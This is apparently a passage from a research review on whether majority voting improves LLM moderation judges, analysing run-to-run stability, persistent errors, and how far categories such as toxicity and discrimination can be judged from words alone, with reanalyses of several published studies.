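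| Judge | Pairs of runs that disagreed, all comparisons | Comparisons whose verdict ever changed | Pairs of runs that disagreed, on those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% |

The judges differ mainly in how many comparisons they judge inconsistently across repeated runs. Within those comparisons, the runs disagree about equally often for every judge. For Gemini, only about a quarter of the inconsistent comparisons had a single dissenting run, and half had a split of seven to three or closer.

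Voting cannot change the result of a comparison when all ten runs agree, as they do on over 99 percent of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari measured only stability, so we can't tell from the data how often a vote would correct the rest. A higher temperature would presumably make the runs disagree on more comparisons.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the same unevenness at a temperature of 1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of calls that went against the judge's own majority. (Ayyagari counts disagreeing pairs of runs, which gives larger numbers: an eight-to-two split has a flip rate of 20 percent, but 36 percent of its pairs disagree.)

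The mean flip rate was 13.6 percent, but the medians were 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. About 28 percent of the questions had a flip rate above 20 percent, and one reached 56 percent. A rate above 50 percent is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. At a temperature of zero, the mean rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent.

These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary moderation judge would vary. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality. The two answers also appeared in random order, so some of the variation may reflect a preference for the first or second position rather than random sampling.

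Yagubyan also estimated how many calls it takes for the majority to settle. A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6 percent of the time. Three calls reached 90 percent on average, and eleven reached 95 percent. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90 percent, and 50 calls still did not reach 95 percent.

### A stable verdict can be wrong

The target in those calculations is the judge's own majority verdict over 50 calls, which may be wrong. Yagubyan describes the flips as incorrect outcomes and estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 of them per run. That holds only if the majority is always right. If a judge mislabels a comment in 90 percent of its calls, its flip rate is 10 percent, but the flips are the correct labels. A majority vote over eleven calls will then return the wrong label more than 99.9 percent of the time.

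In Yagubyan's results, the two models still reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions after 50 calls each. On some of these, one model declared a tie while the other picked a winner. If a question has a right verdict, at least one of two conflicting majorities must be wrong, and more calls to the same model are unlikely to show which.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a larger study, tested 21 judges at a temperature of zero. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a strong position bias even though agreement between their repeated runs was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first position half of the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini's was 12.5 points away. Repeating a call without changing the order would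 mostly reproduce that bias.

Agreement between runs, which Norman and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for a good judge, isn't necessary when the final label comes from a vote. The judge in population A, with a q of 0.8 on every item, gives different labels on about a third of items when run twice, yet with enough votes its majority label is almost always right. For voting, it is better than a judge that is always right on 90 percent of items and always wrong on the other 10 percent.

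Mistaking stability for accuracy can also distort statistics that researchers calculate without reference labels. Some statistical models estimate a judge's error rates from the pattern of its repeated answers, assuming that errors are independent. Zhang and Martinez compared one such model's estimates with the human labels in 42 settings. In all 42, the model underestimated the judge's total error rate (the sum of its false acceptance and false rejection rates), with a median shortfall of 0.31. If errors were independent, a judge that gave nearly every item either ten acceptances or none would hardly ever be wrong, so the model's estimate is too low when the judge repeats its errors.

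Stable judgments let a team make fewer calls. If a team plans to take eleven votes on a yes-or-no label, it can stop as soon as six agree, because the remaining votes cannot change the result. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, call this point decision locking. On tasks with several possible answers and a budget of 16 calls, stopping there saved 28 to 30 percent of the calls and left every final answer, right or wrong, unchanged.

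### Errors that more votes make permanent

In Peng and colleagues' study of written requirements, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checked records of AI coding sessions against the requirements. Over nine calls per requirement, it was usually right on 80.2 percent of the requirements and usually wrong on the other 19.8 percent. On that second group, adding votes lowered accuracy from 10.5 percent with one vote to 6.5 percent with three, 4.4 percent with five, 2.4 percent with seven and zero with nine.

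Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers formed the groups. A requirement belongs to the second group if at most four of its nine calls were right, so the majority of those nine is wrong by definition and the zero was guaranteed. Chance also puts some requirements in the wrong group. One with a true q of 0.55, which voting over enough calls would get right, has a 38 percent chance of being put in the second group.

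The figure for a single vote is better evidence. If every requirement in the second group had a true q of one half and had landed there by bad luck, about 36 percent of its calls would still be right. Only 10.5 percent were, so the model was repeating most of these mistakes. Sorting the requirements with one set of calls and voting with a fresh set would measure the effect without the built-in decline.

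GPT-OSS-120B's overall score on the coding sessions rose by 0.6 points with three votes, then fell to 3.6 points below its single-vote score with nine. The other five models in the test gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes. The exact size of the fall is not very reliable, because the test used only a fifth of the benchmark and the score gives unsatisfied requirements as a group the same weight as satisfied ones. Only about one in six requirements in the full set of coding sessions was unsatisfied, so changing a few verdicts on those could move the score a lot.

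Li and Li found a similar limit when they analysed public data from Llama-3-70B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. As the number of samples per problem grew from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 80.0 to 95.2 percent, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60 percent. On many problems, the model sometimes gave the right answer but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

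### Why agreement did not give a warning

Voting helps some items and harms others, so it would be useful to know beforehand which it will help. Bahuguna found that voting made small models less accurate on most of 198 hard science questions, and tested whether agreement among a few answers could distinguish the two groups. The test used eight answers to each question and accepted the most common one if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it used the majority vote of 64 answers.

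Picking questions by this rule saved about a third of the calls but did not improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was 36.8 percent accurate with the rule and 36.9 percent accurate with 64 votes on every question. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 31.2 percent with the rule and 31.3 percent with 64 votes on every question.

The fact that answers can agree and still be wrong does not by itself explain why agreement was such a poor guide to correctness. Bahuguna originally argued that the models' confidence does not track correctness, but later withdrew this as a common cause and now leaves the problem unexplained. Llama's low accuracy on the questions where its answers agreed most is only weak evidence that greater agreement really goes with lower accuracy. That group had just 35 questions, Llama got about 10 of them right, and it was barely better than guessing overall.

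Bahuguna found clearer reasons why two other warning signs failed. The first was the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens it wrote. A typical Qwen response had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

The second sign was Qwen's confidence at the answer token, which was almost total even when its answer differed from its own majority answer. In a typical dissenting response, it gave the letter it wrote odds of at least 780 million to one over the next-best option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer before the model wrote it. For a judge that writes out its reasons, a very high probability on the word "toxic" may therefore be a poor guide to whether the next call will give the same label, let alone whether the label is right.

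Stronger models also make errors that persist. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from Zhang and Martinez, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across rewordings that kept the question's meaning, and most of those errors were identical in every version. A mistake that persists across rewordings will probably also recur when the original prompt is repeated, so a vote could correct at most the other 40 percent of the errors.

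## What makes a category boundary lexical or context-dependent

Suppose three people try to predict the label of a text. One has only an alphabetical list of its words, one has the text itself, and one also knows who wrote it, to whom, and what came before. Let A be the highest accuracy that anyone could reach with each kind of information. Extra information never lowers the best possible accuracy, so

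$$A_{\text{words}} \le A_{\text{text}} \le A_{\text{context}}$$

A boundary is fully lexical if the label can be predicted equally well from the word list, the full text, and the text plus knowledge of the situation. If the full text allows better predictions than the word list, the label depends on how the words fit together. If knowing the situation improves the predictions further, the label also depends on facts outside the text. People call a category "context-dependent" for either reason.

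An LLM judge usually receives only the text, so in principle it can work out anything that depends on grammar or word order, but it can only guess at facts outside the text. When a label depends on such facts, no number of votes can raise the judge's expected accuracy above the best that the text allows.

### Four properties that often go together

A category can have any one of four properties without the others: certain words predict its label, it has a precise definition, people agree on the label, and the text contains the information needed to assign it. Luo's idea of a lexically well-defined boundary combines the first two, and it is easy to assume the other two as well.

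A gaming forum's moderators might remove "posts that spoil the mood". If they remove nearly every post containing a particular insult, that word predicts the label. But the rule is vague, members disagree about which of those posts were hostile, and the posts don't show which players are friends teasing each other.

A precise definition can be just as unhelpful to someone who has only the text. Suppose a platform defines harassment as a third message in one day to someone who has not replied. If the message is "Good morning", nothing in the text shows whether it is the third, so people who label it from the text would have to guess, and their guesses would differ.

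People can also agree because they all make the same assumption. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia editor who wrote "Great argument!" Raters who saw only those words would probably all call them harmless, but the previous comment contained "you're inherently stupid", so the praise may well be sarcastic.

Finally, a text can contain every relevant fact and still leave the correct label unclear. For example, a shop notice might read, "Customers under 25 get a discount because young people have less money." No word in it signals discrimination. Luo's definition refers to unfair treatment without specifying what makes treatment unfair, and people will disagree about this case.

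A model can miss a category boundary even when the definition is precise, agreement is high and the information is complete. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts on written guidelines for AI-generated images of blind people and people with dwarfism. The guidelines rule out, for example, depicting adults with dwarfism as children. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.65 for the images of blind people and 0.97 for the images of people with dwarfism. General-purpose detectors classed all the images as safe, although 32.2 percent of the first set and 37.5 percent of the second broke the guidelines. The study tested images, so it is not evidence about wording, but it shows that a detector built for other harms can miss a boundary that is clear to people.

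### How the same words come to mean different things

The philosopher H. P. Grice called it implicature when a speaker implies something different from what the sentence means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work," meaning that she isn't going. Similarly, "Your English is so good" contains only praise, but saying it to a colleague who grew up on the speaker's street implies that the colleague seems foreign.

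A remark can also refer to a group without naming it. In another example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, one editor asks, "But what if the user is a lesbian?" and the reply includes "Pigs Are People Too". Raters labelled the reply toxic only when they could see the question, which names the group.

Quotation changes a word's meaning in a different way. Someone who writes "He called me a" followed by a slur is reporting abuse, and the rest of the sentence usually makes that clear. A person with only the word list could not tell this report from an attack. Language models often can, but *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found average error rates between 12 and 16 percent on hate speech.

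Sometimes the word has another sense. One slur for gay men is also British slang for a cigarette, and the rest of the sentence normally shows which sense the writer means.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because even the whole text may not show how the writer means the word. Members of a group sometimes use a slur that targets the group to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, and asked people from the targeted groups how each writer was using the slur. Although the slur was obvious in every post, the annotators' agreement on whether it was reclaimed, and in what way, was only slightly above chance.

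The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, once assuming the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the writer did not. For the slur against Black people, the share who wanted a post reported differed from Perspective's score by 0.42 on average under the first assumption and by 0.14 under the second. Perspective gave each post the same score both times, so the assumed identity must have moved the annotators' share by at least 0.28 on average. Only six people annotated these posts, but the effect is large for a fact that the text often leaves out.

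### Comparisons and readers

Whether an act is discriminatory can depend on how the person treats others. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition under which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a person because of a trait they have. If an employer fires a woman, it helps to know how he treats his male employees. If all his employees are women, the relevant comparison is with what he would have done if she were a man. The dismissal letter may say only "We no longer need you," which doesn't provide either comparison.

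The same problem arises when a chatbot advises a woman who complains of stress to look for a less demanding job. To find out whether the advice is discriminatory, a researcher could send the same complaint from a man and compare the replies. A judge that sees only the first reply can't make that comparison.

Some rules disadvantage a group without mentioning it. Sangiuliano's example is an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma in an area where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school. Whether "Applicants must have a high school diploma" is indirectly discriminatory depends partly on statistics about the local population.

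But discrimination is sometimes easier to recognise from the text alone. Sangiuliano notes that a sexist slur can itself be discriminatory, and "Women need not apply" states outright that women are treated differently from men. Luo's definition also includes text that conveys prejudice or stereotypes, which readers can often recognise without knowing how anyone else was treated.

Psychological harm depends on the reader because Luo defines it partly by its effects, such as distress or damage to well-being. "Skipping dinner now and then is fine" is unremarkable advice for most people, but it could harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. The conversation may have mentioned that recovery earlier, or it may never mention it.

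A researcher can make harm easier to judge by asking whether the text would distress a typical reader. The judge then needs no facts about the actual reader, but the definition may exclude text that harms a reader with an eating disorder. Perspective's definition of toxicity also depends on the effect on readers in general, in this case whether the text drives them out of a discussion.

### Measuring how lexical a boundary is

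One way to test whether a category boundary is lexical is to train a classifier on word counts, ignoring word order. If it predicts the labels almost as well as a model trained on the full text, the boundary is mostly lexical in that dataset. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a classifier that labels every comment harmless still scores well when nearly all of them are.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that corrects for this. They train a model to predict the label Y from the text X, then train the same kind of model on empty texts, so that it learns only how common each label is. The usable information is the difference in their uncertainty, measured in bits:

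$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

They applied this to tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full tweets gave BERT, a language model from 2018, 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount.

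That result partly reflects how the dataset was built. Its creators used a lexicon of hateful terms to find the tweets, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues note, so hateful tweets without such terms are missing. A dataset can even make a task look lexical when it isn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that shuffling the words left 92 to 95 percent of the usable information. Word order matters to the task, since "The dog chased the cat" does not imply "The cat chased the dog", but few of SNLI's examples seem to depend on it.

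A word-count classifier can also miss words that are new to it. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of romance video game fans, found in-group slang in 42.4 percent of the toxic posts it examined on the Chinese platform Weibo. A boundary may be lexical for fans who know the slang but unclear to everyone else, including a classifier trained on other forums.

A second test swaps a key word and checks whether the label changes. People have to label both versions, because a model's labels may reflect a quirk of the model rather than the category. When Yue changed "you" to "they" in replies that fewer than a fifth of raters had called toxic, the share that Claude Haiku flagged fell from 28.4 to 19.5 percent among replies at least two levels down in a thread. The link between pronouns and toxicity is much weaker for human raters, so a researcher who relied on Haiku might overestimate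 it. A single rater called 5.9 percent of otherwise non-toxic comments toxic if they had no second-person word, and 10 percent if they had four or more.

Word swaps are a limited test even when humans assign the labels. Sarcasm such as "Great argument!" has no obvious key word to replace. Replacing "idiot" with "friend" changes what the writer says about the person, so a changed label shows only that the word mattered in that sentence. The same word might not determine the label in another sentence.

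Showing raters the preceding message tests whether missing context affects their judgments. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) take the share of raters who call a post toxic without seeing the previous post and subtract the share who call it toxic when they can see it. Among raters who saw "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" on its own, 36.6 percent found it toxic, compared with 80 percent when raters could see that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable."

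A single earlier message leaves out much of the context, including who the speakers are and how they know each other. Showing more of the discussion may not fix this, because Pavlopoulos and colleagues found in preliminary trials that crowdworkers tended to ignore the additional context. Different people also usually rate the posts with and without context, so some labels would change by chance even if the extra message made no difference. Having a third group rate the posts without context would show how many.

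### Is toxicity a lexical category?

In their main test of human judgments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two groups of crowdworkers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Each group gave three judgments per comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Context changed the label of 13 comments, making nine toxic and four non-toxic, which raised the share of toxic comments from 4.4 to 6.4 percent.

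The label changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2 percent, but this is weak evidence that words usually suffice, because most of the comments were harmless with or without context. Twenty were toxic according to at least one group, and only seven of those were toxic according to both, so the label changed for about two thirds of the comments that either group considered toxic. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, given the small number of raters.

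Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 news comments. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7 percent of them, much as in the earlier study. When raters saw the previous comment, the share who called a comment toxic fell for about 24 percent of the comments and rose for about 10 percent. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier study, where the toxic share instead rose with context.

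The effect on toxic comments is again much larger than the overall effect. Yue reanalysed nearly all of the same news comments, counting ties among the raters as toxic. By that count, the original raters judged 7.2 percent of the comments toxic, while the raters who saw the previous comment judged only 1.2 percent toxic.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that no text is toxic by itself. In their framework, toxicity belongs to an event, which consists of a message, the context and an audience. They score how strongly the audience feels that the message violates a norm (ν) and how much stress it causes that audience (σ), both from 0 to 1. A function g combines the two, and toxicity is zero if either is absent:

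$$\tau = g(\nu, \sigma), \qquad g(0,\sigma) = g(\nu,0) = 0$$

An insult in Chinese isn't toxic to someone who cannot read it. A flirtatious joke meant as a compliment can be toxic if the recipient finds it inappropriate and distressing. Bad news from a doctor may cause stress, but it isn't toxic because it doesn't violate any norm.

Berezin and colleagues propose a definition of toxicity but do not estimate how often words are enough to predict it. Their view is compatible with the finding that most labels stay the same when raters see the previous comment. When strangers argue under a news article, "You're an idiot" will nearly always violate a norm and annoy its target, so the words predict toxicity well even if they are not what makes the message toxic. Berezin and colleagues accept that text-based detectors can estimate norm violations for an assumed or average context. A platform that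 screens messages before anyone has read them can do little more than that.

Recent work on online communities makes it harder to defend judging a comment by an average context. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) notes that moderators of one Reddit community may remove a comment that another would accept. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether language models recognise the comments that Reddit communities value, and found that models often rejected casually profane comments that members liked. The test measured value rather than toxicity, but it shows that whether a swearword breaks the norms can depend on the community.

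A category may be lexical for most of its items and contextual only at its edge. The comments from Wikipedia and news sites support this view of toxicity, but the size of the edge depends on the sample. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed language in tweets with LGBTQ+ terms. In both Italian and Spanish, more than 80 percent of the tweets did not use the term in a reclaimed way, so a rule based only on the term could be over 80 percent accurate while finding no reclaimed uses. By contrast, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that about 59 percent of Chance and colleagues' 300 posts were reclaimed uses. The words and languages differ, and the annotators of those 300 posts had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which probably raised the figure. Still, a marker word can indicate one label in one dataset and the opposite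 label in another.

Borderline items also matter more to voting than their number suggests, because voting can only help on items the judge sometimes gets wrong, and many of those may be borderline.

Lexicality is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies within a category as well as between categories. "Women need not apply" is more lexical than "Great argument!", although the first is discrimination and the second, if sarcastic, is toxicity. Ethayarajh and colleagues provide a way to score single items. They compare the probability that a trained model gives the correct label y when it has the text x with the probability that its counterpart gives when trained on empty texts:

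$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

If the text raises that probability from 25 to 100 percent, the score is 2 bits. If it lowers the probability, the score is negative. To measure lexicality, a researcher could train the model on word lists instead of full texts. A plain insult would score high, while a friendly post with a reclaimed slur would probably score below zero if most posts with that slur were hostile. The scores would still depend on the model and the dataset. But a researcher could use them to test the voting hypothesis more fairly by comparing the vote gain on high-scoring and low-scoring items within one category, where the definition and the source of the reference labels stay the same.

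## What has been measured category by category

Published measurements of voting compare whole categories, such as insults and discrimination, rather than lexical and contextual items within one category. The scores in one such study, Luo's *DialogGuard*, do not follow the pattern that the hypothesis about lexical boundaries predicts.

### Five harms in chatbot replies

Luo took chatbot replies from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), a dataset in which people had labelled replies as safe or unsafe and named the type of harm. The test set for each type of harm had equal numbers of replies showing that harm and safe replies. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus each judged every reply once at a temperature of zero, and 10, 20 or 40 times at 0.7 for a majority vote.

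Luo gives the size of each test set as 400 replies, but the scores suggest 200. Every accuracy is a whole multiple of half a percentage point, and a test with 400 replies would produce quarter points about half the time. With 200 replies, half a point is a single reply. These are DeepSeek's results:

| Harm | One call (%) | 10 votes (%) | 20 votes (%) | 40 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
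| Discrimination | 89.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Psychological harm | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Manipulation | 77.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Privacy violations | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Insults are the harm closest to toxicity, and 20 votes improved DeepSeek's result on them by one reply. The other two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus, gained nothing on insults, according to scores in a longer version of the paper. GPT-4o-mini gained 2.5 points on both manipulation and psychological harm. Qwen-Plus gained 4.5 points on privacy violations, the largest gain in the study.

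Luo applies the lexical explanation to the small gains on all five harms, including insults. The paper recommends majority voting for harms with clearer lexical boundaries. That advice doesn't follow from the scores, because voting did not clearly help on any harm the paper identifies as lexical.

Luo also roughly measured how lexical each harm is by listing telltale words and phrases for it and flagging every reply that contained one. The lists matched 50 percent of privacy violations, 33 percent of psychological harm, 25 percent of discrimination, 19 percent of insults and 14 percent of manipulation. By this measure, insults are among the least lexical of the five, but the ranking is tentative because the lists may have left out many common insults.

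The results are also inconclusive for privacy violations, the most lexical harm by this measure. Voting helped Qwen-Plus but lowered DeepSeek's score by 1.5 points. Luo attributes DeepSeek's loss to "lexically fragile" privacy cues and the higher temperature of the votes, but Qwen-Plus improved at the same temperature.

### Which errors remained after the vote

On psychological harm and insults, DeepSeek's mistakes were mostly safe replies flagged as harmful, and voting barely reduced them. Based on its precision and recall, and assuming 100 harmful and 100 safe replies per harm, a single call caught 99 of the psychologically harmful replies but also flagged 46 safe ones. Both counts were the same after 10, 20 and 40 votes. On insults, a single call caught 92 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 36 safe ones. After 40 votes, it caught the same number and wrongly flagged 35.

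DeepSeek probably repeated nearly all of its false flags, though the totals could also have stayed the same if some replies improved and others got worse. Repeated false flags would fit the premise that errors on contextual harms are mostly shared. But the errors on insults look just as persistent, and the hypothesis predicts that those should be random if insults have a lexical boundary.

Mistaken reference labels cannot account for all of these errors, because another procedure Luo tested corrected many of them. In that procedure, a second call read the first call's score and reasons before giving its own score. On insults, this reduced DeepSeek's false flags from 36 to 18 and raised its accuracy to 86 percent. Asking the same question 40 times had not corrected these errors.

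The one large gain, for Qwen-Plus on privacy, came from flagging more replies. In Luo's longer version, a single call caught 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 safe replies, while the 20-vote majority caught 91 and wrongly flagged 18. The change in temperature and the rule that ties count as harmful could each have caused some of that shift.

Chance could also explain the result. At least 19 replies changed for the better and at least 10 for the worse. If voting made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur in about 14 percent of such tests. With 400 replies and the same percentages, it would occur in about 3 percent. But there are 15 combinations of judge and harm, and 15 independent comparisons would produce at least one result that rare by chance about a third of the time.

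### Ten categories of legal questions

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *SafeLawBench*. They wrote 24,860 multiple-choice questions from legal materials, mostly from mainland China and Hong Kong, and sorted them into ten risk categories. Twenty models answered each question five times, at a temperature 0.1 above their default. The test cannot show whether lexical boundaries matter, because the models had to know or work out the law rather than label a text. It does show how much the gain from voting varies between categories and models.

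Voting raised the average accuracy of 18 of the 20 models. Accuracy hardly changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose five answers varied least. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied most, gained most and improved in all ten categories, including by 6.3 points on employment questions. It had refused 721 questions, about 3 percent of the total, so replacing refusals with answers could explain only part of the employment gain.

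Voting didn't always help when a model's answers varied. Vicuna-13B's answers also varied a lot, but voting lowered its average accuracy by 0.6 points. About 31 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 43 percent for Vicuna-7B. Cao and colleagues attribute the loss to low accuracy combined with high variation, which is consistent with the mathematics of majority voting.

The gains for two of the larger models, in percentage points, were as follows:

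| Category | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| National security and public safety | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Domestic violence | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Housing and property | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Consumer rights | +0.5 | +2.9 |
| Privacy and data protection | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| Legal rights and obligations | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| Employment | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| Animal welfare | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| Family and child law | +1.3 | +2.0 |
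| Miscellaneous | +0.1 | +2.6 |

For these two models, the choice of model affected the gain more than the category did. Llama's smallest gain is larger than GPT-4o's largest, and the categories that gained most differ between the models. Family law gained the most for GPT-4o but was among the lowest for Llama. The correlation between the two models' gains is about −0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only ten categories.

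The exact size of the gains is less certain. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave at least three right answers out of five on 82.8 percent of questions. A majority vote over those answers should therefore be right at least 82.8 percent of the time, but its reported accuracy is 81.2 percent. Llama's figures have the same mismatch, with at least three right answers on 78.8 percent of questions and a reported vote accuracy of 76.6 percent. The two sets of figures must come from different answers or count the questions differently, and the true gains may be larger than those in the table.

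Some questions were also flawed. Language models had converted much of the legal material to multiple choice, and people who checked a random sample found that 89.8 percent of the questions were correct.

### Posts about an election

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models separately label whether each of almost 100,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who introduced self-consistency.) For 1,000 of the posts, the researchers compared the models' labels with the majority label of three crowdworkers.

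Each model judged each post once, at a temperature of zero, and the vote combined the judgments of three models, so the study tests voting across models rather than repeated sampling from one model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the panel's labels match people's labels well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire. They base this on recall against the crowdworkers' labels, which averaged 85 percent for speculation, 81 percent for conspiracy, 64 percent for hate speech, 62 percent for sensationalism and 49 percent for satire.

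High recall is easy to reach for a category that the models assign freely. Depending on the model, they labelled between a third and nearly three fifths of all posts as speculation. Cohen's kappa, another measure in the study, corrects for the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the share of posts on which the labels agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The panels' average kappa was 0.62 for conspiracy but 0.31 for speculation, the category with the highest recall.

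None of these figures is a gain from voting. To find the gain, we can compare the average three-model panel with the average single model:

- On conspiracy, kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.62.
- On speculation, it rose from 0.30 to 0.31.
- On hate speech, it rose from 0.38 to 0.43.

Agreement with people was highest for conspiracy because single models already agreed with people on that category. Voting increased agreement most for hate speech, where agreement was lower. The models labeled only 4 to 9 percent of posts as hate speech, so the estimate depends on a few dozen posts in the sample of 1,000.

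The gain from voting is unknown for satire. The published table gives each of the six models the same kappa for satire as for sensationalism, which is almost certainly a misprint. The study does show low agreement on satire after voting, but that is compatible with a large gain, no gain or a loss.

Wang and colleagues also name the best panel for each category, which they chose by comparing many panels on the same 1,000 posts. The best panels' scores are probably a little too high, because some of their lead over the other panels is due to luck. The averages over all panels avoid this problem.

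### Comparing the safety of two replies

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on deciding which of two chatbot replies was safer, with ties allowed. The 2,303 pairs covered five domains, and trained annotators supplied the reference labels. At a temperature of zero, the share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from zero for Mixtral 8x7B to 5.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, and was at most 1.6 percent for eight of the judges.

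These rates are low, so repeated calls at that temperature would have left most verdicts unchanged. They are also averages over all domains, so they can't be used to test the hypothesis, which requires knowing whether verdicts about toxicity varied more than verdicts about self-harm.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report agreement with the annotators for each domain, for single judges and for panels. One panel consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The gain in the last column is the panel's agreement minus the average agreement of its three members.

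| Domain | Pairs | Average member (%) | Panel (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 428 | 67.7 | 69 | +1.3 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 73.3 | 75 | +1.7 |
| Misinformation | 131 | 57.0 | 60 | +3.0 |
| Self-harm | 108 | 54.7 | 59 | +4.3 |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 58.3 | 63 | +4.7 |

The panel gained least on toxicity, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict if it applied to panels. This is weak evidence because the gain on self-harm amounts to about five pairs, and most of it comes from outvoting Command R Plus, which agreed with the annotators on only 47 percent of the self-harm pairs. Sexually explicit content was the only domain where the panel did better than its best member.

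The toxicity domain is also broader here than in most datasets, because its definition includes discriminatory language. Two of the categories the hypothesis contrasts are in the same row of the table.

In another experiment, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether wording causes errors. They put an apology in front of a reply, left the rest unchanged, and asked the judges whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The right answer was a tie, since the harmful content was still there. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic version, and GPT-4o did so most of the time. An apology is as easy to recognise as an insult, but it caused an error that most repeated calls would probably make.

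### How many items and categories a fair test needs

A gain of two points is hard to detect with a few hundred items. Suppose a single call and the vote differ in correctness on a share d of the items, and the true gain is δ. With n items, the standard error of the measured gain is roughly √(d/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

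$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}$$

If majority voting changes the correctness of 5 percent of the items, a study needs about 980 items to detect an accuracy gain of two percentage points. If voting changes 10 percent, the study needs about 1,960. With 200 items and 5 percent changed, the smallest gain a study could reliably detect is about 4.4 points.

Testing the hypothesis means comparing two gains, each with its own sampling error. To detect that voting helps toxicity two points more than discrimination, a study would need about 1,960 items in each category if voting changes 5 percent of the judgments, and twice as many if it changes 10 percent. Tests of this size are feasible, since *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content (2024)* used 20,000 comments for each policy. However, that paper tested how well single judgments followed a policy, not whether voting improved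 them.

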